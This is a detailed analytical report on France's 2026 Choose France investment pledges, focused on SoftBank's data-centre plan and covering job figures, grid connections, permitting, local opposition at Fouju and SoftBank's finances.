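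SoftBank's three sites would also need about 8,600 construction workers, but the government almost certainly left them out of its jobs total. Including them would leave only about 7,000 jobs for all the other companies, and VGP and Amazon alone promised 8,000. Adding SoftBank's construction jobs and excluding VGP's and Amazon's would give about 15,750, which is also close to the official figure. But Business France described Amazon's jobs as permanent, so it had no obvious reason to exclude them.

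Counting only permanent jobs would also fit earlier practice. The French government's press kit for the 2022 summit, *Sommet Choose France*, put the total at 4,000 "emplois pérennes" (permanent jobs).

The official jobs figure therefore leaves out most construction jobs, but it counts other jobs generously. VGP accounts for a third of the total, or 5,000 jobs. Most of these would be with tenants of its business parks, and some tenants may move staff from older premises nearby. Phoenix's 500 jobs include indirect ones and depend mostly on sites it has not named.

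### Investment per job

SoftBank plans to spend €45 billion on sites that would employ 900 people once running, or €50 million per job. Amazon's four logistics sites would cost a little over €400 million and employ more than 3,000 people, or about €130,000 per job.

The summit totals show the same shift towards data centres. The French Treasury's *Sommet Choose France 2021* (2021) put that year's pledges at €3.5 billion and 7,000 jobs. The French Foreign Ministry reported 8,000 jobs for 2023, and Campus France reported 10,000 for 2024. The table uses the totals published at the time because the government has not revised the job figures to match its later series.

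| Summit | Investment | Jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €3.5 billion | 7,000 | €0.5 million |
| 2022 | €6.7 billion | 4,000 | €1.7 million |
| 2023 | €13 billion | 8,000 | €1.6 million |
| 2024 | €15 billion | 10,000 | €1.5 million |
| 2025 | €40.8 billion | 13,000 | €3.1 million |
| 2026 | €93 billion | 15,600 | €6 million |

Without the six data-centre plans, the 2026 pledges would average about €1 million per job, less than in 2022, 2023 or 2024. Outside data centres, foreign companies were therefore promising at least as many jobs per euro as before.

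The €50 million figure mostly reflects SoftBank's cost and is a poor guide to what France pays or gains. Much of the money would buy equipment, some of it made abroad, and the figure leaves out local taxes, electricity sales and work done by the data centres' customers. It also leaves out the construction jobs, which could matter a lot. SoftBank did not say how long these jobs would last. If each of the 8,600 lasted five years, they would provide 43,000 years of work, as much as the 900 operators would do in 48 years. If each lasted one year, they would match less than ten years of operations.

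Amazon's ratio also leaves out possible job losses. New warehouse jobs can replace jobs in shops or at competing delivery companies, and a warehouse that creates 700 jobs today may need fewer workers after its next round of automation.

A more useful figure for public policy is how much France gives up for each job. The reductions in electricity tax and network charges available to large data centres are worth about €140 million a year for a site drawing 1 GW. If SoftBank's first phase qualified for both and ran at full power, they would come to roughly €430 million a year, or €480,000 for each operating job. France would be forgoing this money rather than spending it, and without the reductions SoftBank might build elsewhere and pay no French electricity tax. Even so, the amount per job is large enough that jobs alone are a poor argument for the subsidy.

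The government's better argument is that data centres also create jobs at their suppliers. Business France expects the planned equipment factories at Dunkirk to employ 350 people, and Liebherr is adding more than 200 jobs in Colmar to make engines for data centres. Together, they would create over 60% as many jobs as SoftBank's three data-centre sites, for a much smaller investment.

### What happened to earlier pledges

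Three days after the summit, franceinfo, the public broadcaster's news site, reviewed the pledges made since 2018. *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* ("That does not make for industrial momentum", 2026) concluded that the sums promised had kept growing but that their effect on the economy, particularly on jobs, needed qualifying.

The government has published little that shows whether companies carried out the projects they announced. In 2023 it had a map of 88 projects from earlier summits that were complete or under way. The 2026 press kit has a larger map, covering announcements from 2018 to 2025, under a heading about concrete results. But Business France sorted the projects by type of activity, such as manufacturing or research, and did not mark which ones companies had finished, started or abandoned.

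Business France did not list cancelled projects either. Its totals for 2018 to 2022 are the same in the 2023 and 2026 kits, so if any of those projects failed in between, it did not deduct them. Readers cannot tell how much of the €88 billion "in investments" since 2018 companies still intend to spend.

Business France probably has the information to give a fuller account. It supports investors from first contact to finished project, and its teams work on nearly 60% of the foreign projects it records, according to its *Investissements internationaux en France*. A list of all 231 earlier announcements, with the status of each and the money spent so far, would show whether most of the criticism is justified.

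The kit has one box on a 2025 announcement that is "now taking shape", the chip-packaging venture of Foxconn, Thales and Radiall. The companies had only begun preliminary talks at the 2025 summit, but on 1 June 2026 they laid the foundation stone near Bordeaux. They expect to start production at the end of 2029 and eventually employ 800 people, but are still looking for other industrial partners to support the investment.

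Some of the entries for returning investors give better evidence. The Spanish bakery group Vicky Foods invested €100 million in a factory in Burgundy, has created more than 150 permanent jobs there and is now adding €25 million. Marcegaglia doubled its planned investment at Fos-sur-Mer, which suggests that it still wants the steelworks, though the plant is not yet running. But returning investors are not a representative sample, because companies that gave up on their projects are unlikely to come back to the summit.

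The government's main evidence on data centres is that 11 of the 13 companies that made pledges at the two 2025 summits had secured at least one site by June 2026. Elsewhere in the kit, Business France wrote that "more than 75%" of 13 developers had done so, with the November 2025 summit for French companies also included. Both figures can be right, since 11 out of 13 is 85%, but the agency did not explain why the number of companies was still 13 after it added a third event.

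Eleven out of 13 is a good result after a year, but it counts companies rather than money, and a company with one site qualifies even if most of its pledge is still unassigned. Brookfield and the Emirati partners, for example, pledged up to €70 billion between them in February 2025. The costs they later published for Cambrai and the first phase at Fouju add up to only about a quarter of that, though later phases at Fouju would raise the share.

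Securing a site is also an early step, and the developer still needs permits, a grid connection, financing and usually a customer. The government's figure is good evidence that most of the 2025 investors were serious, but it is little help in predicting how much they will build.

### Fewer foreign projects

EY (2026) published its annual survey of foreign investment on 21 May, eleven days before the summit. EY counts public, definite announcements of new or expanded sites that create jobs. It found 852 such projects in France in 2025, the most in Europe for the seventh year running, ahead of the United Kingdom with 730 and Germany with 548.

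However, the French total had fallen by 17% in a year, compared with 7% across Europe. It was nearly a third below the 2022 peak of 1,259 projects, and below the 985 of 2020, the first year of the pandemic. France's share of European projects fell from 19% to 17%.

The number of new or expanded foreign factories fell by 15%, to 354, and the number of research centres fell by 47%. By EY's count, German companies' projects in France have fallen by just over half since 2022, from 209 to 101, and American companies' projects by a third, from 248 to 166. EY wrote in its summary that companies from both countries had halved their investments, but its figures support this only for the Germans.

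Jobs held up better. Foreign projects created about 28,000 jobs in France in 2025, down 4%, while the European total fell by 25%. But EY found that 5% of the projects accounted for half of the jobs, mostly in logistics. Similarly, a few warehouse and business-park companies accounted for most of the jobs pledged at the 2026 summit.

EY also surveyed 200 international executives in February and March 2026. Of these, 57% planned to invest in France that year, down five percentage points from a year earlier, and 69% expected no improvement in the country's attractiveness for at least two or three years. They complained most about economic conditions (36%) and political stability (33%). Low-carbon power was named as a strength by 27%, and the same share named energy costs as a weakness.

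In the summit press kit, Business France cited France's first place in Europe but left out the 17% fall. The French Foreign Ministry's website presented the summit as showing what France's attractiveness produces, such as factories, data centres and laboratories. That is a fair use of the ranking, but France can rank first in Europe while losing projects faster than the rest of the continent.

The survey and the summit total are compatible because EY counts each project once, whatever it costs. SoftBank's three sites would add at most a handful of projects to EY's count, which fell by 173 in 2025. A few very large data centres can therefore produce a record total in euros while the number of ordinary investments falls.

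### Factories and the wider economy

The Baromètre industriel de l'État, which Business France included in the press kit, is a better measure of industrial activity than the summit total. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate compiles it by subtracting the number of factory closures and major cutbacks from the number of significant openings and extensions. It counts an opening when production starts, so a pledge has no effect on it until then. The balance was +19 in 2025, down from +88 in 2024.

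The barometer covers French as well as foreign companies, and it counts sites without measuring their output. It would also miss most of SoftBank's plan, because data centres are not factories. Even with these limits, the fall from +88 to +19 is hard to reconcile with an industrial revival. Only about 4% of the money pledged in 2026 would go to factories, so the pledges would do little to reverse the fall.

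Business France acknowledged that industrial activity was slowing and blamed worse international conditions. It also defended the wider economy, citing growth of 0.8% in 2025, which was higher than in Germany or Italy, as well as inflation of 0.9% and an increase of about 1.2 million employees between the end of 2019 and early 2026. Unemployment was still above 8%, which can happen despite job growth when the number of people looking for work also rises.

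The figures had worsened by late October, when the statistics office, Insee, confirmed that business investment had fallen for a fourth consecutive quarter in a near-recession, according to 24matins' *Choose France affiche 15 milliards d'euros malgré le climat d’incertitude* (2026). The article also mentioned political instability, uncertainty over the 2027 budget and the effect of the war in the Middle East on production costs.

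The German newspaper Handelsblatt asked in its coverage of the June summit whether record pledges could offset France's political instability, weak public finances and slowing reindustrialisation. In *Macron holt 93 Milliarden Euro nach Frankreich*, the business school HEC Paris's summary of that article, the economist Tomasz Michalski blamed delays to investment projects on prolonged political instability, as well as the global slowdown and trade tensions. He was more hopeful about the public finances, which he thought stronger growth and technological progress could help.

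The pledges could not have prevented the weakness of 2026, because little of SoftBank's €45 billion was likely to reach builders before the company had leases and permits. It is fairer to criticise Macron for presenting the total as proof that his policies were working. Investors who choose France for its nuclear power and large sites are responding to real advantages, but their plans are weak evidence of whether a car-parts maker or a chemicals company finds it worth expanding there.

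### Who benefits from French electricity

Supporters and critics of the data-centre plans both appealed to digital sovereignty. Business France said the data centres would contribute to it, while critics saw foreign companies using French electricity to run American chips, perhaps for American customers.

Much of the ownership of the data centres would be foreign. SoftBank, Brookfield and Phoenix, all based outside the European Union, account for €59 billion of the €79.5 billion pledged for data centres. The plans behind the other €20.5 billion have at least some European ownership. Nebius is Dutch, Verne belongs to the French firm Ardian, and MGX's partner is the French state bank Bpifrance. None of the six plans has an American lead investor.

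American influence would come mainly through the chips and the customers. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, is a partner in Campus IA and in HPE's laboratory at Grenoble. If the US government restricts exports, a data centre that already has its chips can keep running, but its operator would struggle to expand it or replace the chips.

Customers raise a different problem, which is that American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, including in France. SAP is seeking the SecNumCloud qualification, which is meant to limit this risk, but the investors' summit entries for the six large data-centre plans include no commitment to seek it.

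Mistral argued for reserving electricity for European firms. It has a commercial interest in this, since it competes with American AI developers and needs a lot of power itself. Its argument depends on how scarce power is. France's surplus would cover the 6 GW of data-centre capacity in one of Business France's two counts, but not the 15 GW in the other if all of it were in use. If the larger figure is right, a foreign company that reserves a gigawatt today could leave less for a European one in 2030.

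Good grid connections are scarcer than electricity. The first five fast-track sites have an initial 3.8 GW between them. SoftBank's site at Bosquel (1 GW) and Brookfield's at Escaudain (0.7 GW) account for 45% of that, not counting anything SoftBank gets at Dunkirk. European companies are not excluded, since Mistral is itself a partner at Fouju, another of the five.

The government replies that France has more surplus electricity than any other EU country and expects production to keep growing. It also regards data centres as useful customers, because their steady demand helps pay for new nuclear and renewable plants. This is reasonable while the surplus lasts, but it does not address what happens if demand catches up, when early investors would already hold the best grid connections.

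A reservation would also be hard to design. Under EU law, a company set up in France generally has the same right to do business there as any other, whoever owns it, so a rule based on the owner's nationality would probably be challenged in court. It could exclude projects that European firms need, since Mistral's campus relies on Emirati money and American chips. Microsoft has agreed to rent some of Mistral's computing capacity, and France would have to decide whether that counts as European use.

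The state might do better to require developers to offer part of their capacity to European customers on published terms in return for a fast-track connection. This would make the projects somewhat less attractive to investors, but it would address Mistral's main concern without blocking the investment.

Business France also answered that France is building up more of the AI supply chain. It pointed to Schneider's equipment factory, the Foxconn and Bull server line, and a contract worth several billion dollars for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to supply connectivity components to Amazon's cloud division. It also named four companies developing processors: SiPearl, VSORA, Kalray and Arago.

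All of this could bring France more income from the AI boom. It would reduce French dependence on Nvidia only if one of the processor companies succeeded on a large scale, and Business France gave no sign that any of the summit's data centres had ordered chips from them. Sovereignty is therefore a weak justification for the 2026 pledges as they stand. France would gain some control because the buildings would be on its territory and under its laws, but the most difficult technology would still come from elsewhere.

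### The November summit for French companies

The government launched a separate Choose France for French companies in November 2025. Two days later, Le Monde's editorial *Réindustrialiser la France nécessite davantage de cohérence* (2025) argued that publicity could not bring industry back and that the event only underlined the growing gap between official optimism and the state of the economy.

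The second edition took place in Paris on 23 November 2026. The government presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion, of which 81, worth €14.9 billion, were new, according to economy ministry figures reported in Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). The other 192, worth €27.6 billion, were already public.

| Edition | Projects | Total | New projects | New money |
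|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 151 | €30.4 billion | 30 | nearly €10 billion |
| November 2026 | 273 | €42.5 billion | 81 | €14.9 billion |

The figures for the first edition come from the government's press kit. The two totals add up to €72.9 billion, but only about €25 billion of that is new money. Companies had already announced the projects that make up the rest, and some of these may have appeared at both summits.

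The largest project in 2026 was a plan by Groupe ADP, which runs the Paris airports, to spend €9.5 billion modernising Charles de Gaulle and Orly. If the ministry counted it as new, it made up nearly two thirds of the €14.9 billion, and the other 80 new projects averaged less than €70 million. If not, it was about a third of the older money. 24matins also highlighted a €1.6 billion aviation-biofuel plant that the Lyon company Elyse Energy plans in south-western France. Small and medium-sized companies were behind most of the projects, and energy and the environment was the largest sector, with 67 projects.

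Several news organisations confused the two totals or put only one in the headline. The summary of Euronews' *Nearly €15 billion in new investments announced at all-French Choose France summit* (2026) attributed the €14.9 billion to all 273 projects. The Spanish edition's *Macron anuncia 42.500 millones de euros en inversiones industriales* (2026) gave the full €42.5 billion in its headline. RTL's *42,5 milliards d'euros d'investissement, 273 projets, défense du bilan économique d'Emmanuel Macron* (2026) also led with the larger figure, though its summary gave the amount of new investment. RTL described the event as a chance for Macron to defend his economic record.

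At Airbus in Toulouse on the day of the summit, Macron promised to protect €350 million of aid for aviation research and announced special industrial zones with simpler procedures. The zones respond more directly to the slowdown in factory openings than more investment pledges would, but they will take time to have any effect.

The November count was clearer than June's, despite the confusion in the headlines, because the government separated new projects from old ones and gave an amount for the new ones. It has never done this in the headline total for foreign investors, even in 2025, when about half of the €40.8 billion repeated pledges from three months earlier.

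## Grid connections, permits and local opposition, June to December 2026

When SoftBank announced its first phase, it had not signed a lease at Bouchain or announced a building permit for any of its three sites. A week after the summit, Chang reported that officials and investors were already warning that grid limits and slow approvals could delay the new data centres. By December, one of the sites was in RTE's fast-track procedure, and SoftBank had obtained a form of fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project. It is still unclear how the company will power Loon-Plage, the largest site.

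### From a pledge to a working data centre

A developer first needs land, which in France often belongs to a public body. That body invites proposals and picks a winner, but the winner rarely gets the land straight away. Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque's *Promesse de bail à construction* (2026), the port authority's blank contract for a data-centre plot at Dunkirk, promises the winner a construction lease. Such a promise, like the preliminary lease that EDF and SoftBank plan for Bouchain, normally reserves the land while the developer applies for permits.

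The developer also asks RTE for a certain number of megawatts. RTE works out which lines and substations it would have to build or reinforce, and makes a technical and financial offer. The developer reserves the capacity by accepting the offer. A connection agreement later settles the work, the cost and the dates.

Environmental review usually begins while RTE is still studying the connection. A large data centre has hundreds of backup diesel generators, enough to bring it under the French rules for industrial sites that can pollute. The developer has to write an impact study on matters such as noise, water, air and wildlife. The regional environmental authority (MRAe) then publishes a non-binding opinion on it. The developer has to answer the opinion in writing, and opponents can cite it in court.

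Residents then comment in a public inquiry or consultation, and an independent commissioner reports on it. The prefect, who represents the state in each département, decides whether to authorise the site.

The building permit is a separate decision, usually made by the mayor. *France Attracts Major Data Center Investment* (2025), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the authorities have to know a building's category before they can apply the local planning rules. A decree of March 2023 settled the category for data centres. If the local plan doesn't allow that category on the site, the plan has to be changed first.

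Construction comes last, although developers often clear and level the ground earlier. Opponents can still challenge the permits in court at this stage, and lenders tend to wait until any case is over.

Microsoft's data centre project in Alsace gives an idea of how long permitting takes. The company unveiled the €2 billion project in mid-2024, as part of its pledge at that year's Choose France. In August 2026, Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace* reported that the public inquiry had ended in a favourable opinion, despite opposition from environmental activists and some residents, and that the prefect could now examine the plans. The project took more than two years to reach that stage. At the same pace, SoftBank would reach it in the second half of 2028, the year in which it hopes to open its first sites. Microsoft may have had delays specific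 to its project, but SoftBank clearly has to move faster to meet its target.

### Waiting for a connection near Paris

Data centre operators in the most congested parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than it takes to get the permits and build the data centre, according to a study by the region's planning agency, Institut Paris Region. Loupia (2026) summarised the study for the technology site Clubic in November.

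A shortage of lines and substations explains only part of the wait. The agency also blamed "phantom" projects, which hold a place in RTE's queue but may never become data centres. A developer can reserve more power than it needs, or reserve power for a plot it hopes to sell at a higher price once connected. Either way, other developers can't have the unused capacity.

Slides by Marquet (2026) of the engineering school Mines Paris also list phantom projects among RTE's main concerns, along with the sharing of new equipment between users and the load curve, which is a site's actual consumption over time. The load curve matters because a data centre that fills up slowly can leave much of its reserved capacity idle for years.

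The energy regulator, CRE, has adopted a "use it or lose it" rule to free some of this capacity. Since August 2025, grid operators have been able to reduce a reservation if consumption lags behind the forecast, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). An existing site keeps the highest power it has drawn in the past five years plus 25%. A data centre that reserved 1,000 MW but never drew more than 400 MW would keep 500 MW. Developers that signed their agreements after the rule took effect get no compensation.

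The rule should discourage companies from reserving far more than they need, but it works slowly, because a project that forecasts its first consumption for 2029 can't fall behind that forecast until then.

Among the 2026 pledges, the wait for a grid connection matters most for Verne and Ardian, which plan about 250 MW near Paris by 2030. A developer that joined the queue in 2026 in one of the areas with the longest waits might not be connected until 2035. To meet their 2030 date, the partners need an existing reservation, a site in a less crowded area or a place in the fast-track procedure.

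### 6 GW or 15 GW of secured power

The two figures for secured power in the press kit by Business France, 6 GW and 15 GW, probably cover different groups of projects.

The 15 GW is probably the sum of all reservations, because it fits a series from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an article on a regional news site, reported that data-centre projects had 5 GW at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026. Its headline refers to reserved capacity. A total of 15 GW around the turn of the year would fall between the last two figures.

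The 6 GW figure appears in a passage about the 13 companies that made pledges at the two 2025 summits, and Business France credits the government's task force with helping to secure the 6 GW. It is most likely the share of the 15 GW that belongs to projects the task force has supported. It could also be outdated, since the total passed 6 GW sometime in 2025 by the Shift Project's count.

The larger figure is the better measure of how much grid capacity is already reserved, though by October it was also out of date. It is a poor forecast of consumption, because France had only about 1.5 GW of data centres installed at the end of 2025. Reservations have since reached about 14 times that amount, and some of them must be for capacity that will never be used.

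The Shift Project warned that data centres could consume up to 117 TWh a year by 2050. That is more than France's record electricity exports of 2025, and is what 21 GW of data centres would use running at a little under two thirds of full power. The think tank also found that French companies accounted for only 9% of the reserved capacity, or roughly 1.9 GW if the share applies to the October total. This supports Mistral's worry about who will get the power, although much depends on how the Shift Project classified joint ventures such as the one at Fouju.

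### RTE's fast-track connection

The fast-track procedure is meant for users too large for an ordinary connection. CRE introduced it in a decision of 7 May 2025, according to Bracewell. It connects a site directly to the 400-kilovolt network, which carries power from the large nuclear plants. Lower-voltage lines couldn't deliver a gigawatt to one customer without a lot of reinforcement.

A site qualifies if it needs more than 400 MW and suits the network technically. RTE then aims to connect it in three or four years. The government chose the first five sites.

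| Site | Initial capacity | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel, Somme | 1,000 MW | SoftBank and Sesterce |
| Escaudain, Nord | 700 MW | Data4 |
| Fouju, Seine-et-Marne | 700 MW | Campus IA |
| Montereau, Seine-et-Marne | 700 MW | EDF and Opcore |
| Port of Dunkirk, Nord | 700 MW | None announced for the port's tender |

These are starting amounts. Campus IA, for instance, plans to reach 1.4 GW at Fouju, twice its initial allotment.

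It is unclear when the three or four years begin. Business France expects the first sites to connect in 2028 or 2029, which fits a start in May 2025, when the regulator approved the procedure. But Fouju's developers signed the first connection agreement only on 26 January 2026. Counting from then, Fouju would connect in 2029 or early 2030, too late for its first phase, due in 2028. RTE may have started work before the signature, or the first buildings may run on a smaller temporary supply.

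The fast track solves only the electricity problem, which is the one that takes longest around Paris. A project in the procedure can still fail its environmental review or lose a court case, and its developer can still decide not to build.

### Projects of major national interest

The law of 26 May 2026 addresses permits by extending PINM status to large data centres. Parliament created this status for factories in the Green Industry Act of 2023.

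Business France wrote only that industrial-scale data centres can qualify "subject to conditions". Under the 2023 act, a factory project must be particularly important for the ecological transition or national sovereignty, judged by its investment and jobs, among other things. The government then designates the project by decree. If the test for data centres is similar, developers will have to rely mainly on sovereignty, because their sites employ few people. Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026) reported in October that the government considers France's existing data centres, which number more than 350 according to a note by the environment agency Ademe, too few to guarantee digital sovereignty.

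A project with the status gets help in four areas:

- **Local plans.** The state can change a local plan that stands in the way, instead of waiting for the municipality to do it.
- **Building permit.** The state can issue the permit, with the agreement of the local authority.
- **Grid.** The project can get priority or a faster connection.
- **Protected species.** The developer can more easily get an exemption from the ban on destroying protected species or their habitats.

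PINM status helps a developer show an overriding public interest, which EU law requires for an exemption from species protection rules. The developer must also show that no satisfactory alternative exists and that the species will remain in good condition. A developer that could have built on an old industrial site nearby might still be refused an exemption because it had an alternative.

Business France does not list the environmental review or the public consultation among the procedures that PINM status shortens. The local authority also has to agree to the state's building permit, so a hostile council could still cause a long delay. PINM status is therefore most useful where the municipality wants the project but has an outdated plan or too few staff to handle the project.

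### How much of SoftBank's 3.1 GW has a connection

Bosquel is the only one of SoftBank's three sites that clearly has a place in RTE's procedure.

| Site | Planned capacity | Land | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon-Plage | about 1.7 GW | No agreement announced | Unclear |
| Bosquel | 1 GW | Joint venture selected | Fast track, initially 1,000 MW |
| Bouchain | 0.4 GW | Preferred bidder | Not among the first fast-track sites |

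If SoftBank could use the 700 MW at the port of Dunkirk, its three sites would have a total of 2.1 GW, counting Bouchain at its full size. That would still be 1 GW short of the first phase.

However, the 700 MW probably belongs to another project. In February 2026 the port authority, Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque, published its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, a call for proposals to build a data centre or supercomputer in its zone for large industries, with bids due by 15 May. The 21-hectare plot is a former refinery site, and RTE would supply it with 400 to 700 MW through a priority connection, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *Port of Dunkirk Data Centre*. The upper figure matches the fast-track allotment.

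SoftBank's plan is also too big for that plot. Campus IA is using about 70 hectares for 1.4 GW at Fouju. At the same density, SoftBank's 1.7 GW would need about 85 hectares, four times the area on offer. In SoftBank's release, which StorageNewsletter reprinted, the heads of the port and the city described the company's project as coming "alongside" the tender.

The port does not appear to have announced a winner. SoftBank may also have bid, and winning would give it up to 0.7 GW more in Dunkirk. Until a winner is announced, the safer count for the first phase is 1.4 GW, at Bosquel and Bouchain, with no known connection for Loon-Plage before November.

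Even the 0.4 GW at Bouchain is an assumption, based on the size of the data centre that EDF wants there. Neither EDF nor SoftBank has announced how much power RTE will deliver to the site. The project is also right at the threshold for the fast track, which is for sites above 400 MW. But the site once had a power station, so it should already have strong lines, and RTE may need to do much less work than at a new location.

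### What SoftBank obtained in November

On 10 November, the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe reported on SoftBank's 1.3 GW project in a single sentence, which 东方财富网 carried. Cailianshe did not name the site or explain what it meant by "fast-track status".

Two procedures fit that description, RTE's fast-track connection and PINM status. PINM seems more likely because it is a legal status that the government grants to a project, while RTE's fast track is a way of connecting a site. The law had also been in force for only a few months, so a first group of designations in the autumn would be plausible. But the item is probably a translation of an English headline, so one word in it isn't enough to decide between the two.

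Loon-Plage is the most likely site because it most needed a decision and is the only one of the three with planned capacity above 1.3 GW. The decision could therefore cover about three quarters of the campus, with the rest to follow.

Bosquel is possible too. SoftBank plans 1 GW there, and cooling and electrical losses could raise the site's total demand to about 1.3 GW if the 1 GW covers only the computers. SoftBank might also have found one of the additional sites for the second part of its plan, in which case the decision would add nothing to the first phase.

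The benefit to SoftBank depends on the procedure. PINM status would let the state change the local plan and issue the building permit, and could give the project priority on the grid. RTE's fast track would give SoftBank a route to a grid connection but no help with the permits. Under either procedure, SoftBank would still need an environmental authorisation and a building permit before starting construction.

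If the decision was about the grid at Loon-Plage, the first phase would have an identified source for 2.7 GW of its 3.1 GW. The power would arrive three or four years after November 2026, between late 2029 and late 2030, in time for SoftBank's promise to complete the whole first phase by 2031. That would leave little room for delay, because SoftBank would also have to install and test more than a gigawatt of equipment. If the decision was about Bosquel, Loon-Plage would still have no known connection six months after the summit, and 2031 would look unrealistic for more than half of the first phase.

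### Opposition at Fouju

Campus IA wants to put up 11 buildings, each 20 metres high, in Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. About 100 people held a protest picnic against the plan at the end of May 2026, according to *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report of 5 June carried by Terra Daily.

The developers held an early, voluntary consultation of residents with the national commission for public debate from 12 October to 23 November 2025, according to Marquet. A dispute over the detailed plans still followed. Marquet also noted that the industry has begun to worry about its "social acceptability".

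The regional environmental authority called the scale of the project "extraordinary" and estimated that the campus would use around 850 MW of power. RTE will supply only 700 MW at first, so the developers will need a larger connection before they can run all 11 buildings at that level.

AFP compared the 850 MW with the consumption of 200,000 typical French homes, but that number of homes is much too low. *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance* (Loupia, 2026) reported an estimate by Data for Good, an association of volunteers who work with data, that a 400 MW data centre planned at Gauriaguet, north of Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 homes. On that basis, 850 MW would match the consumption of more than 1.5 million homes. AFP's figure may be based on the power that homes draw at peak times, about 4 kilowatts each, which they draw for only a small part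 of the year.

The local environmental group FNE 77 objects mainly to pollution. The campus would have 613 backup generators, which the operator has to test regularly. The group's head, Jean-François Dupont, also fears that the site will heat the surrounding area in summer and that its 680 cooling systems will release PFAS, chemicals that barely break down in nature.

These effects are real, but their size is harder to judge. Operators can test generators briefly and a few at a time, so yearly emissions may be modest, but a long power cut could set hundreds of diesel engines running at once. Some refrigerants are PFAS or break down into them, and how much escapes depends on which ones the developers choose and how well they maintain the equipment. The heat is the most certain effect, because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, acknowledged that there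 was no plan to reuse all of it.

Wochenmayer supports the campus. He said that it is 2.8 km from the village and that other projects proposed for the area would have brought more traffic. He also expects it to bring in millions of euros a year in local revenue. The village's budget is €650,000, and running costs take up 90% of it, leaving about €65,000 for everything else. Even €1 million a year would be about 15 times that amount. Ideas so far for spending the money include new pavements, a renovated school and home help for residents.

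FNE 77 accepts that the tax income could be significant, but argues that the planning documents play down the disruption the project would cause. It also objects that Fouju would receive a lot of tax income per resident, while neighbouring villages would have the same construction traffic, and perhaps the same exhaust fumes, for a smaller share or none. Dupont, who lives about 10 km away, does not oppose all data centres, only "monsters like this one".

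Some residents seemed undecided. One told AFP that the campus would bring money and jobs, but disliked the plan for a prison next to it. The developers promise 300 to 500 jobs.

On 1 June, Business France described Campus IA as under construction, but four days later AFP reported on planned buildings, public comments on the project and residents' fears of disruption once work began. Business France may have meant site preparation. If so, Campus IA took longer than sixteen months to get from pledge to main construction, and SoftBank should allow at least as long.

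### Farmland, water and noise at SoftBank's sites

SoftBank's three sites do not appear to have met organised opposition on the scale of Fouju's by early December. This is weak evidence that residents accept them, because the plans are at an earlier stage. People at Fouju had an impact study and an official opinion to examine, with a count of the generators and cooling systems. SoftBank has so far told local residents little more than the planned capacity and number of jobs.

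The choice of land should help at two of the sites, because people in Bouchain and Loon-Plage are used to heavy industry. Bouchain had a thermal power station, and Loon-Plage is beside a large industrial port. EDF paid particular attention to whether the project could fit into its surroundings when it selected SoftBank for Bouchain.

Bosquel is more likely to see a dispute over farmland because it is in a rural part of the Somme. At the same power per hectare as Fouju, a 1 GW campus would cover about 50 hectares. The local federation of municipalities has already set the land aside as a development zone and itself chose SoftBank's joint venture, so the main local authority supports the project. Fouju's mayor also supports the project there, but that did not prevent protests.

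Fouju also gives a rough idea of the noise and exhaust to expect at the other sites. At Fouju's ratio of generators to megawatts, Bosquel would need about 440 generators if Fouju's 613 serve the full 1.4 GW, or about 720 if they serve only 850 MW. Loon-Plage would need well over 700 in either case. Enclosures and distance can reduce the noise, but cooling fans run day and night, and the nearest homes at Bosquel or Bouchain may be closer than 2.8 km.

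Water use is harder to predict. Data for Good estimated that the data centre at Gauriaguet would need as much water each year as 209,000 people. SoftBank's site at Bouchain would have the same 400 MW capacity, but the estimate may not apply there. Data centres that cool by evaporating water use a lot of it, while those with sealed circuits and fans use very little on site but need more electricity. Such estimates can also include the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. SoftBank does not appear to have announced which cooling system it will use at any of the three sites.

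The government considered local acceptance when it drew up its list of 63 sites suitable for data centres, according to Business France. That probably means the support of mayors and councils, who expect tax revenue from the sites. Residents and associations have their say later, in the public consultation and then in court. For SoftBank, that stage is likely to start in 2027, if it applies for permits early enough to open its first site in 2028.

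## SoftBank's means of paying for the plan, to December 2026

SoftBank can probably afford a minority share of the plan's €45 billion first phase but would struggle to pay for all of it. Lenders would have to provide most of the money, and they usually want a tenant first. SoftBank Group does not appear to have announced a tenant, lender or financing agreement for France by early December.

### Cash, debt and holdings

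For an investment company such as SoftBank, the value of its holdings matters more than its profit in any one year. SoftBank prefers to measure its financial health by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt (debt minus cash) divided by the value of its holdings.

That ratio was 15.9% at the end of September 2026, according to a summary of the latest results by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026). SoftBank had ¥5.0 trillion (about €27 billion) in cash, and its holdings, less net debt, were worth ¥59.8 trillion. These figures imply net debt of about ¥11.3 trillion (€62 billion).

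| End of | Holdings | Net debt | Loan-to-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ¥31.4 trillion | ¥5.7 trillion | 18.0% |
| December 2025 | ¥39.0 trillion | ¥8.1 trillion | 20.6% |
| March 2026 | ¥48.3 trillion | ¥8.2 trillion | 17.0% |
| June 2026 | ¥83.1 trillion | ¥10.8 trillion | 13.0% |
| September 2026 | ¥71.1 trillion | ¥11.3 trillion | 15.9% |

The first two rows come from the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR, 2026). The holdings and net debt in the other three rows are calculated from SoftBank's net assets and ratios.

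SoftBank's net debt doubled in 18 months, but the ratio of net debt to the value of its holdings fell because the holdings grew faster. In spring 2026, the holdings rose by about ¥35 trillion in three months. Most of that gain probably came from SoftBank's listed subsidiary Arm, because SoftBank's valuation of OpenAI didn't change and its profit on Intel shares was only about ¥1 trillion over the half-year. By the end of September, the holdings had lost ¥12 trillion of the gain.

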